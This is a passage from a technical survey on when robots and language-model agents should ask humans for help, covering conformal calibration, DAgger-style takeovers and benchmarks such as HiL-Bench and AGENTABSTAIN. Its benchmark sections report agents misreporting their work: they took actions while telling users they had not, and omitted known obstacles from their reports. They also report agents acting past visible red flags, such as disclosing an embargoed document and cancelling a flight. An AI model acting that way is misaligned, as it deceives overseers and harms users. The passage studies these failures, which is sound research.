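| Sorting, simpler rule | – | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, never asking | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asking | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets, but it asked for help in most runs. In the kitchen, some tasks failed even though the plan was right. The guarantee doesn't cover these failures because it assumes that the robot can carry out its plans. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour answer options labelled D and E, the kitchen plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the help rate rose to 86%. These help rates are now mainly of historical interest because they depend on models from 2023, though the proof also applies to newer models.

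Some instructions are ambiguous, so a low help rate isn't always good. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) therefore counts three errors separately: asking when the instruction is clear, acting confidently on a wrong plan, and asking the wrong question. If someone wants a soda and the robot asks whether they'd like a Coke, a Sprite or an apple, it is right to ask, but it shouldn't include the apple. In this method, the model first retrieves three similar examples with explanations and reasons about which options fit. This reduced unnecessary questions while keeping the guarantee.

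Another way to reduce questions is to fine-tune the model. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) notes that help rates can become prohibitive when the user demands a high success rate. It adds a training penalty that applies when both the right action and at least one other pass the cut-off. The fine-tuned planners asked for help less often than those trained with earlier methods.

*Conf-Gen* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a chatbot, which has no fixed list of options. A language model rates how ambiguous the user's question is, and calibration sets how low the rating must be for the chatbot to answer instead of asking for clarification. This guarantees, with at least a chosen probability, that the chatbot will have asked enough questions before it answers. Raising that probability made the chatbot ask more questions.

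### What an average rate leaves open

Calibration controls the average failure rate over tasks like the calibration examples, but not the rate for any particular step or type of task. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) points out the same limit in a similar guarantee for groups of models. Suppose 80% of a robot's tasks are routine and 20% involve something dangerous. If it succeeds in 95% of the routine tasks and 45% of the dangerous ones, its overall success rate is 85%.

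The failure rate among the robot's unassisted actions can also be much higher than ε. In the kitchen test, KnowNo had the wrong plan in 13% of runs and acted without asking in 33%. If it didn't ask in any of the runs where its plan was wrong, 39% of its unassisted actions would have been wrong. This is a worst case, but users could be badly mistaken if they take "85% success" to mean that the robot is right 85% of the time when it doesn't ask.

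Guaranteeing a very low failure rate requires many labelled examples. With N examples, the smallest failure rate ε that the method can guarantee without asking about everything is 1/(N + 1), or about 0.25% for 400 examples. A guarantee of one failure in 10,000 tasks would require 9,999 examples. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples, so labelling 9,999 would take around 37 hours, and a new kind of task would require a new set of labels.

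Option E only partly solves the problem of a missing option. In the microwave example, the person might have meant a third bowl, in the cupboard. The right answer would then be E, but E has a probability of at most 0.03, which is below the cut-off. The person can still stop the robot when it asks about the other two bowls. If only one bowl had been above the cut-off, the robot would have put it in the microwave without asking. Such mistakes count towards the allowed 15%, provided they are as common in new tasks as in the examples.

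That condition is hard to meet for language-model agents. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that standard conformal methods don't directly cover runs in which each step depends on the whole history. KnowNo avoids this problem by calibrating on complete tasks, but it still needs the right option at every step of every example, as well as the model's output probabilities. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most frontier models don't consistently provide those probabilities.

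A planner needs more than the risk of failure to decide whether to ask, even if that risk is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues point out that two states with the same risk can call for different responses if the agent can recover from only one of them. A 15% chance of choosing the wrong mug may be acceptable when the same chance of putting metal in a microwave isn't, but KnowNo applies a single cut-off to both.

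### Adjusting the threshold when the expert changes

New tasks can stop resembling the examples when the expert's behaviour changes. KnowNo computes its cut-off once, before the robot starts work. But ConformalDAgger keeps adjusting its interval around the robot's planned action during the run, so its guarantee doesn't require new tasks to resemble old ones.

The argument is simple when the expert's action is available at every step. Since the interval's width stays within a limited range, the widening after misses and the narrowing after hits must nearly cancel out over time. After T steps, the share of misses differs from the intended share, α, by at most

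(B/η + 1)/T,

where B is the largest possible error and η is the step size. If η is a tenth of B, the difference is at most 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000. With α = 0.1, the robot's interval could therefore miss the expert's action 21% of the time over 100 steps. When the expert acts only occasionally, the guarantee takes longer to become useful. The simulated runs of Zhao and colleagues lasted at most 100 steps, and the interval was back at its starting width for each new round, so the experiments matter more than the bound.

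In one simulation, a robot carried a cup to a goal, and the expert switched to a different goal partway through. The expert also stepped in without a request at about 20% of steps. Before the switch, ConformalDAgger made almost no requests. In the round with the switch, the expert's share of steps rose to about 60% under ConformalDAgger, compared with about 30% under EnsembleDAgger, and ConformalDAgger's next policies matched the new goal more closely. When the expert kept the same goal, or only the robot's starting position changed, the two methods performed about equally well.

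The method depends on the expert making corrections without being asked, because the interval stays the same while the expert does nothing. In the wiping test on a real robot, the interface randomly prompted the operator for a correction with 20% probability. A busy supervisor who waited for the robot to ask might never reveal the change, and the robot would confidently continue in the old way.

### Unclear instructions and missing skills

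A robot can be unsure because it doesn't know what the person wants or because it can't do the task. Asking a question helps only with the first problem, and the second requires a demonstration or correction. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that distinguishes the two.

Their robot's policy proposes ten possible movements. A learned model of the environment predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words. Another model then compares the descriptions with the instruction and gives each a probability, along with the option "none of the above". A conformal cut-off determines which options remain:

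- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the person a question, adds the answer to the instruction and checks again.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take control and correct a movement. The system later trains a small additional network on these corrections.

For example, a person asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of "my dominant hand", but all ten movements lead to the hole on the right. A model might simply choose the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues have it first list what the person could mean and estimate how likely each meaning is. The probability of an option y is then

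P(y) = Σ P(y | meaning) × P(meaning | instruction).

Suppose the model assigns an 80% probability to the person being right-handed. If it matches options to meanings perfectly, the right-hand hole gets 0.8 and "none of the above" gets 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.15, both options remain, so the robot asks. If the person is left-handed, only "none of the above" remains, and the robot asks for a correction. By asking, the robot finds out that it lacks a skill, which it couldn't tell from the original instruction alone.

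Yuan and colleagues also calibrate differently from KnowNo. When several options are acceptable, KnowNo's calibration requires keeping at least one of them, while theirs requires keeping them all. Their robot is therefore more likely to ask about a preference than to guess it.

The system was calibrated on 80 examples with a target of 85%. The table below gives success rates from a hardware test in which a robot put a cup in one of two bins, with 20 trials for each type of instruction.

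| | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 35% | 35% |
| Choosing among movements without calibration | 80% | 50% |
| Calibrated choice with questions | 85% | 65% |
| Training on EnsembleDAgger's corrections | 40% | 50% |
| Training on HG-DAgger's corrections | 50% | 55% |
| Calibrated choice, questions and corrections | 90% | 80% |

Questions helped mainly with ambiguous instructions, as intended. The corrections then raised success further, but the robot also acted wrongly in 6 of the 40 trials, up from 3, because it no longer stopped to ask. These numbers are too small to show a trend. The comparison with HG-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger is also uneven, because those policies seem to have run without the step that chooses among ten movements. That step alone accounts for much of the gain.

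The system needed less human control than the other two methods. People acted at 6% of steps in the cup task, compared with 10% under HG-DAgger and 16% under EnsembleDAgger. On a harder task, inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. However, Yuan and colleagues count a question as one step of human effort. They leave out the switching delay and the time HG-DAgger's expert spends watching, so the small difference from HG-DAgger on the second task means little. The guarantee also assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct, which is a strong assumption for precise movements.

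### Learning when to yield without the expert

Calibration needs examples with the expert's answers, and these may not exist before the learner meets a new kind of task. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control") to study this situation. A learner first masters a set of training tasks alone. It then faces different tasks with an expert available, and a rule decides at every step which of them acts. The rule's designer can use only the learner and the training tasks.

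The benchmark covers 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms, with trained policies or programs as experts. Each step of expert control reduces the score by a set fraction of the average reward per step. Danesh and colleagues vary that fraction from 0 to 1 and combine the results, so a rule has to work whether the penalty for using the expert is small or large.

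Choosing a threshold is hard without the expert, so the proposed solution is to simulate the expert on the training tasks. A deliberately weak learner trains on a few of these tasks, the fully trained learner acts as the expert, and the threshold that works best for this pair is kept. Methods that used this procedure performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

None of the 23 methods performed best in more than three environments. One of the strongest handed control to the expert at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal. Rules based on the learner's confidence in its next action did better than a novelty detector in 10 environments, which suggests that an unfamiliar scene was often a poor indicator that the learner needed help.

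More complex rules could do much better in principle. Danesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network as the gate, with access to the expert and the test tasks. In 10 environments, it scored far above the best method that followed the benchmark's restrictions. Choosing better thresholds for the existing rules made little difference in most environments, so the main weakness was the rules themselves. The trained gates usually worked better when their input included the scene itself than when it included only the learner's internal signals, perhaps because training a learner to work alone does little to produce signals that show when it needs help.

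The success of random handovers probably depends on the benchmark leaving out the switching delay, as the proofs about queries also do. With a realistic delay, random handovers would be much less appealing, and the ranking of the other methods could change too.

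## Benchmarks of whether language-model agents ask for missing information

KnowNo and similar planners choose from a short list of options, so they are uncertain when two or more options score above a cut-off. A coding agent usually has no such list. It may work for an hour before it reaches a decision that its instructions don't settle, and it can nearly always guess plausibly and continue. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents ask for the missing information in this situation.

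### HiL-Bench: tasks that no agent can finish without asking

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 tasks that leading models could already solve and removed or confused some of the information. Half are software tasks, in which the agent changes a large codebase. The other half are database tasks, in which it writes a query to answer a question. Each task contains three to five blockers, and there are 1,131 in total:

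- Missing information (42%). A question asks about "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how quick a stop has to be.
- Ambiguous requests (36%). A query has to cover "countries in the Middle East", and people disagree about which countries those are.
- Contradictions (22%). A question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

Missing information counts as a blocker only if the agent can't find or guess it. For example, a missing port number doesn't count if any experienced developer would try 8080. Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without a way to ask, and at least one model usually passed it when given all the missing information.

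Most blockers become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in database tasks when it had full access, but 11% when it could read the task and ask questions but couldn't look at the database. The benchmark therefore tests the mid-task decision that a robot's gate has to make, as well as whether a model can spot a vague request.

Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the human, using a list of the blockers and their answers. If a question targets one of them, the agent gets the exact answer. Otherwise, the reply is always "irrelevant question". Very broad questions also get this reply, and a question that covers two blockers resolves only one. In a check against human judgements, the model recognised 91% of valid questions. Trinh and colleagues then added more phrasings to the list for tasks where the model did badly.

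### What Ask-F1 rewards

The benchmark has two scores. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of three attempts. Ask-F1 measures the questions themselves. Let P be the share of questions that target a blocker (precision) and R the share of blockers that the agent resolves (recall). Then

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a blocker, has 8% precision and 80% recall, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it resolved the same four blockers with only five questions, its precision, recall and Ask-F1 would all be 80%. An agent that asks one question, resolves one blocker with it and guesses the rest has 100% precision and 20% recall, so its Ask-F1 is 33%.

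The agent with one question therefore scores more than twice as high as the agent with 50, although it left four blockers unresolved and the other agent left only one. That ranking makes sense if every question interrupts someone separately, but much less sense if the person answers all 50 in one sitting or if a wrong guess wastes a week of work. Ask-F1 has no term for the switching delay, L, or for the harm from a mistake, so it can't show which agent is more efficient to work with.

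### The first results

The table gives the results that Trinh and colleagues published in April 2026. All figures are percentages.

| | Pass@3 with all answers supplied | Pass@3 when the agent has to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
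| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

The drop in Pass@3 is enormous, but it partly reflects the rule that an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. On the database tasks, which have four blockers on average, Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of them. If each were an independent 61% chance, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and at least one of three attempts would succeed in 36% of tasks. Its actual score was 39%. So an agent can ask about most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. (The same sum gives GPT-5.4 less than 1%, far below its 17.3%, so its successes must have been concentrated in certain tasks.)

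The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task. Most of their reasoning failures on database tasks came from a false belief they formed early, such as a wrong idea of what a column meant, which left them with no reason to ask. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but about two-thirds of them were too broad or off target. Claude asked good questions about databases, but only a quarter of its questions about code addressed a blocker. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fall back on common engineering patterns in software tasks because they know so many of them, while an undefined business term is easier to recognise as a gap.

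Claude also sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. This accounted for 45% of one class of its failures when it couldn't ask, which isn't very damning because it had few other options. The share was still 40% when it could ask. Each figure comes from only 20 failed runs, which a language model classified.

### Scores in December 2026

These results are out of date. On Scale Labs' current *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, the top three models are Muse Wonder 1.0 (79.67), Claude Fable 5.2 (77.33) and Grok 4.7 (76.00). GPT-6 Astra scores 65.32 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59.00. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance.

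The leaderboard's score column has no label, but the scores are almost certainly Pass@3. A score of 79.67% matches a whole number of tasks, 239 of 300. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex score 9.67 and 4.33, close to their combined Pass@3 in April (9 and 4) and far from their Ask-F1 (34 and 28). Opus 4.6 is still listed as the best model in the commentary beside the column, with 24%.

Some older models now score much higher than they did in April, which suggests that the test changed. Opus 4.6 has gone from 24 to 38.33 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 20 to 35.33. Comparisons within the current ranking are safer, and in that ranking Fable 5.2 solves twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6. The April models passed between 75% and 89% of all tasks when they had all the information they needed from the start, and the best agents now do about as well when they have to ask for it.

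Pass@3 counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which overstates an agent's usefulness because a user normally wants the first attempt to work. With a Pass@3 of 79.67%, the success rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 41%, if all tasks are equally hard, to nearly 80%, if the same tasks succeed every time. Pass@3 also does not measure how many questions the agent asked. Of the 300 tasks, 200 are public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

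### Rewarding good questions

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask. They used Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, and reinforcement learning with these rewards:

- +0.3 for a question that targets a blocker
- −0.1 for a question that is irrelevant or repeats one the agent has already resolved
- at the end of the task, the share of blockers that the agent asked about.

If a task has four blockers and the agent asks about three of them but also asks two irrelevant questions, it earns 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45.

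In a task with four blockers, a question that hits a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward, and a miss subtracts 0.1. Asking is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a hit is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. That threshold is low, and someone whose time is valuable would want a larger penalty for misses.

After training on 120 tasks of one type, the model had higher precision, recall and Pass@3 on 30 new tasks of the same type. It also improved on the other type, though by less. For example, a model trained only on database tasks asked better questions about code. This suggests that the model learned more than which database terms tend to be vague, since that alone would not have helped with code. However, 30 tasks per type is a small test, and the same simulated human judged the questions in training and in testing.

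### Changing the instructions

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. The agents rarely asked questions under the default settings. Some harnesses strongly discourage questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code, or prevent them altogether.

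The researchers then added detailed guidance on when and how to ask, and a new tool for asking. Codex's Pass@3 rose from 7% to 53%, and its questions per run rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code's Pass@3 rose only from 3% to 15%.

Codex and Claude Code responded to different wording. Codex improved most when told that it must ask and would fail otherwise. The same instructions took Claude Code only to 12%, with about one extra question per run. Earlier instructions had let Claude Code skip a question if it could work out the answer from the codebase, and it kept finding patterns in the code that seemed to settle the matter. It responded better when Trinh and colleagues ruled out even implicit answers from the code, which raised its Pass@3 by 22% in relative terms but did not help Codex.

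Instructions alone raised Codex's score by 46 points, so its low default score is weak evidence of what GPT-5.5 can notice. The gain isn't a reason for users to copy the instructions. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers, so telling the agent to ask is always correct on that benchmark. In ordinary work, many tasks have no missing information, and an agent that refuses to infer anything from the code would interrupt people with questions it could have answered by looking there.

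### Paired tasks, with and without a reason to stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on two versions of each task. In one, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing parameter or a record that contradicts the request, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always asks gets zero.

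The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, all written by language models. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed. Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. These models are older than the current HiL-Bench leaders. On average, models acted correctly in 81% of the complete tasks and correctly held back in 59% of the incomplete ones.

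A model that completed the normal version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop in the version where it should have stopped. Agents were also no more careful when a task involved changing something, such as making a payment or deleting data. They held back correctly in 59% of those tasks and in 62% of tasks that only asked for a report. A good gate would treat these cases differently, since a payment is much harder to undo than a report. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

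Unlike HiL-Bench, this benchmark ends when the agent asks a question, so it doesn't test whether the question was good or whether the agent could have used the answer.

### A missing fact and a missing skill

Liu and colleagues found that the kind of problem mattered more than when it appeared. Agents got both versions of a pair right 61% of the time when the problem was a missing or broken tool, but only 40% of the time when it was missing, ambiguous or conflicting information.

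A likely reason is that a missing skill tends to leave evidence, while a missing fact may leave none. A robot that can't thread a ring leaves the ring stuck against the cylinder, and an agent that calls a broken tool gets an error message. But suppose an agent decides that a "quick" pit stop is one under 25 seconds. Its query runs without errors and returns a believable number. Every step looks like thousands of others in its training data, so a novelty test has nothing to detect. Five copies of the model might all choose 25 seconds, so their disagreement would be low too. An estimate of risk would help only if the agent had failed on similar hidden requirements before and someone had told it so.

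More training on the task wouldn't supply the missing information either, because the next person who asks about quick pit stops may mean 20 seconds. The agent has to recognise when instructions allow several answers, and its confidence in its own answer is a poor indicator of whether they do.

However, agents don't always act on evidence they can see. Liu and colleagues' agents did worst on conflicting evidence, where two sources disagree and the agent can read both, and got only 28% of those pairs correct. In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem came up during the work, the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output and went ahead anyway. For example, GPT-5.4 noted that a document was confidential and under embargo, then produced its contents.

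An agent can also know about an obstacle and not report it. In 2.6% of the runs where Liu and colleagues' agents should have held back, they took the action and then told the user that they hadn't. OpenAI's newest models have a milder form of this problem. In two tests reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. The system card's overview, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the unreported obstacles as "known obstacles", so better detection wouldn't have helped. A supervisor who reads a report that mentions no obstacles has no reason to check the work.

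### Asking about the facts that matter

HiL-Bench counts every blocker equally, and an agent must resolve them all. In most real tasks, some missing facts would change the result and others wouldn't. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark built around this difference. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and a set of records, and a human or simulated operator has facts about today that the records omit or get wrong.

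In one task, two vehicles take passengers from door to door. The recorded deadline for vehicle 1's return is 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 also has a new deadline, 10:40, but this doesn't affect the best plan. Tang and colleagues call a similar but inconsequential change like this a twin. An agent that asks about everything will learn both new deadlines, while one that considers what affects its plan should ask mainly about vehicle 1.

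A computer program calculates how much each fact matters. The loss of a plan x, written ℓ(x), is 1 if nobody could carry the plan out. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan costs more than the best possible one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of knowing a fact is then

Δ = min over x of max{ℓ(x) if the fact is false, ℓ(x) if it is true}.

Δ is the loss that even the safest plan might suffer if the agent doesn't know the missing information. Say the best route is 100 km without the new deadline and 120 km with it. The 120 km route works in both cases but is 20% too long if there is no deadline, so Δ is 0.2. For a twin, Δ is 0.

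The value of a fact can depend on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's deadline has a Δ of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. The Δ of a 25-minute limit on rides instead rises from 0 to 0.141 once the other facts are known, so no fixed ranking of questions could place both facts correctly.

The table shows how four models did before they received any feedback on a plan.

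| | Questions per task | First plans that couldn't work | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models were given all the facts, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information. The models learned relevant facts only slightly more often than their irrelevant twins. On 17 larger tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

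GPT-6.1 Sol solves 62% of HiL-Bench, so its results on Ask2Decide are surprisingly poor. The type of missing information may explain part of the difference. A HiL-Bench task usually contains some trace of the blocker, such as the undefined word "quick". In Ask2Decide, a record can give a clear but outdated return time, and the agent has to suspect the problem without any cue.

After the operator rejected a plan, the agents could revise it twice, and they recovered well on the smaller tasks. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which hardly asked anything, cut its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62. Tang and colleagues therefore score asking by the first plan only. This scoring suits work where a bad first plan does damage, but if a person reviews every plan anyway, a rejection can be an easy way to find out what is missing.

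OpenAI describes a similar standard for its own models in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), which says the model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can keep working on other parts of the task while it waits, but it holds off on consequential decisions until the person replies.

### Simulated people and real ones

Most of these results depend on a simulated person. To see how real people answer, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The participants weren't experts in routing or staffing, so they had notes with the hidden facts and could see whether each plan would work.

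People and an ordinary simulated operator, a language model with the same notes, differed most in how they replied to a wrong plan. People left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong, while the simulated operator left it out in 7%. People also wrote shorter replies. Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a calibrated simulator, which left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies. On an average of 11 measures, it was about half as far from human behaviour as the ordinary simulator.

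The effect on the plans was smaller than one would expect from these figures. On the same 22 tasks, 33% of first plans were unworkable when people replied to the agent, and 49% when the ordinary simulator did. After revisions, the rates were 8% and 6%. People were therefore less helpful than the simulator after a mistake but, if anything, easier to work with before one, perhaps because they disclosed slightly more facts per reply. Replacing the ordinary simulator with the calibrated one also made little difference in a test with one model and 24 tasks.

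HiL-Bench's simulated human gives a complete and correct answer to every question it recognises, which a real colleague would not always do. But it treats "Is there anything else I should know?" as irrelevant, whereas a colleague may well list three things in reply. Tang and colleagues similarly told their participants to answer only questions about a specific object. These rules prevent an agent from getting every answer with one broad question, but they also rule out what may be the most efficient way to ask when switching is slow, since a broad question interrupts the person only once.

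## Experiments in which a stronger model or an expert steps in for a language-model agent

The benchmarks in the previous section test whether an agent asks for a fact it needs. They can't show whether help would have been worth more at step 5 than at step 20, or whether an interruption would have spoiled a run that was going well. Answering those questions requires stepping in during runs and observing the results. In most of the experiments below, the helper is a stronger language model, which researchers can call thousands of times.

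### Takeovers of a few steps during training

DAgger carries over most directly to the training of agents. A small model often learns to use tools by cloning a larger one's demonstrations, which leaves it open to the same drift as a cloned robot policy. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) adds takeovers to the training data as follows:

1. The learner clones a first set of complete demonstrations by the expert, here the larger model.
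2. The learner attempts the training tasks alone.
3. In each attempt, the computer picks a step at random, restores the situation at that point and lets the expert act for K steps.
4. A fresh copy of the small model trains on the demonstrations and the expert's new steps together. The learner's earlier steps stay in the text as context, but the model doesn't train to repeat them.

A takeover has a fixed starting cost even when the expert is a model, because the expert must first read the run's whole history. The provider can then store that history, and rereading it costs about a tenth as much. Suppose the history is 20,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and each expert step adds 400 tokens of output at five times the price of input. The first step costs as much as 22,000 tokens of input, and each later step about 4,000. Three steps in a row cost about 30,000, while one step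 in each of three runs costs 66,000. This first reading corresponds to the switching delay in the formula for supervisor burden.

The next table shows the shortest takeovers that clearly improved on the first cloned policy and at least matched the best policy cloned from a larger set of demonstrations. HotpotQA questions require several Wikipedia searches, TB-Dev contains command-line tasks, and ALFWorld contains household tasks in a text-based simulation. The cost includes the first set of demonstrations.

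| | Expert steps per takeover | Gain over the first policy (points) | Gain over the best cloned policy (points) | Saving in expert cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 20% |
| TB-Dev | 3 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 83% |
| ALFWorld | until the end | 4.0 | 1.1 | 5% |

On TB-Dev, increasing the number of demonstrations from 1,520 to as many as 15,209 raised the cloned policy's score by at most 2.2 points, while 760 three-step takeovers raised it by 7.7. But there are only 70 test tasks, and the 95% interval for the lead of the policy trained with takeovers over the best cloned policy runs from 0.4 to 10.4 points. On ALFWorld, the corresponding lead could be due to chance.

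On TB-Dev, three-step takeovers scored 7.8 points higher than one-step takeovers and added only 11% to the expert's cost. Letting the expert finish the task brought no clear gain over three-step takeovers on TB-Dev or HotpotQA, but on ALFWorld it scored 3.8 points higher. The paper gives no method for choosing the length of a takeover other than trying several.

The expert can also skip the runs in which the learner succeeded, which cut the expert's cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld. This version kept only the takeovers that ended in success. It came within 0.14 points of the version that used every run, but only after the later steps of long takeovers were automatically discarded. On HotpotQA, dropping everything after the third step removed 1.6% of the retained text and raised accuracy by 0.34 points. The expert may also have been struggling in long takeovers, which would make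 their last steps poor examples.

Reinforcement learning from the same initial policy needed four to six times as much compute to match one-step takeovers on HotpotQA, so short takeovers are a compute-efficient way to improve a small agent. But the expert always stepped in at a random point, so the experiments don't show whether a gate would have found better points.

### Asking only when the expert can solve the task

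A stronger model also fails at many tasks, and its failed attempts cost as much as its successful ones. *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks the expert only about tasks that it can probably solve. The learner is a small deployed web agent that receives tasks one at a time. If it fails, the expert (GPT-4o) may attempt the same task from the beginning. If the expert succeeds, the learner trains on both the failed run and the successful one, which can improve its performance only on later tasks.

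The gate keeps a record of earlier failures, each marked y = 1 if the expert then solved the task and y = 0 if it didn't. After a new failure, it finds the most similar tasks in the record and estimates the chance that the expert will succeed:

p = Σ yᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/κ).

dᵢ is the distance between the descriptions of the new task and task i, and κ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. With κ = 0.16, tasks at distances of 0.08, 0.16 and 0.24 get weights of 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. p is then 0.51 if the expert solved only the nearest of the three, and 0.19 if it solved only the farthest. The gate makes a request when p is at least 0.35 on MiniWoB, a set of short browser tasks, or 0.30 on TimeWarp, whose tasks are longer. It also makes a request when the weights add up to less than 0.5, because the record then contains too little evidence.

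The system also shortens the two runs before training. It keeps the three or four expert actions that the learner is least likely to take and the three or four of the learner's own actions that it is most likely to repeat. The table shows how many tasks the learner solved at the first attempt, with the number of requests in brackets. DPO and SimPO are methods for training a model to prefer one example to another.

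| | Request after every failure | Gate | Gate and shortened runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB (125 tasks), DPO | 37.5 (87) | 38 (70.5) | 40.5 (65) |
| MiniWoB, SimPO | 44.5 (76.5) | 42 (55.5) | 40.5 (63.5) |
| TimeWarp (150 tasks), DPO | 41 (105) | 39.5 (82) | 39 (76.5) |
| TimeWarp, SimPO | 50 (97.5) | 46 (73) | 46 (77) |

Without any help, the learner solved 30 tasks on MiniWoB and 14 on TimeWarp, while the expert solved 84 and 73. The full method made 22.6% fewer requests on average and used 52.1% less computing for training, mostly because of the shortened runs. Zhang and colleagues call its success comparable, but it fell in three of the four comparisons. Each drop is about as large as the variation between runs, so any one of them could be chance. On TimeWarp with SimPO, the gate saved 24.5 requests and the learner solved four fewer tasks, about one for every six requests saved. Saving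 requests is worth that loss if each one takes an hour of someone's time, but not if it costs a few cents.

The gate was only moderately better than random choice. In a replay of 111 failures on TimeWarp, 40 of which the expert could solve, the gate made 85 requests and found 35 of the 40. The same number of random requests would have found about 31. The gate also estimates only whether the expert will produce a demonstration, not how much the learner would gain from it.

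### Handing uncertain steps to a larger model

During a task, a stronger model can take over a single step and then hand control straight back. In Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, a small model proposes each action, and a large model replaces the proposal if the small one seems too unsure. The measure of uncertainty is

u = −(1/L) Σ log pᵢ,

where L is the number of tokens in the proposed action and pᵢ is the probability that the small model gave to token i. The user chooses an average number of calls to the large model per task, and the computer sets the threshold on u from 100 practice runs, much as ThriftyDAgger turns a budget into thresholds.

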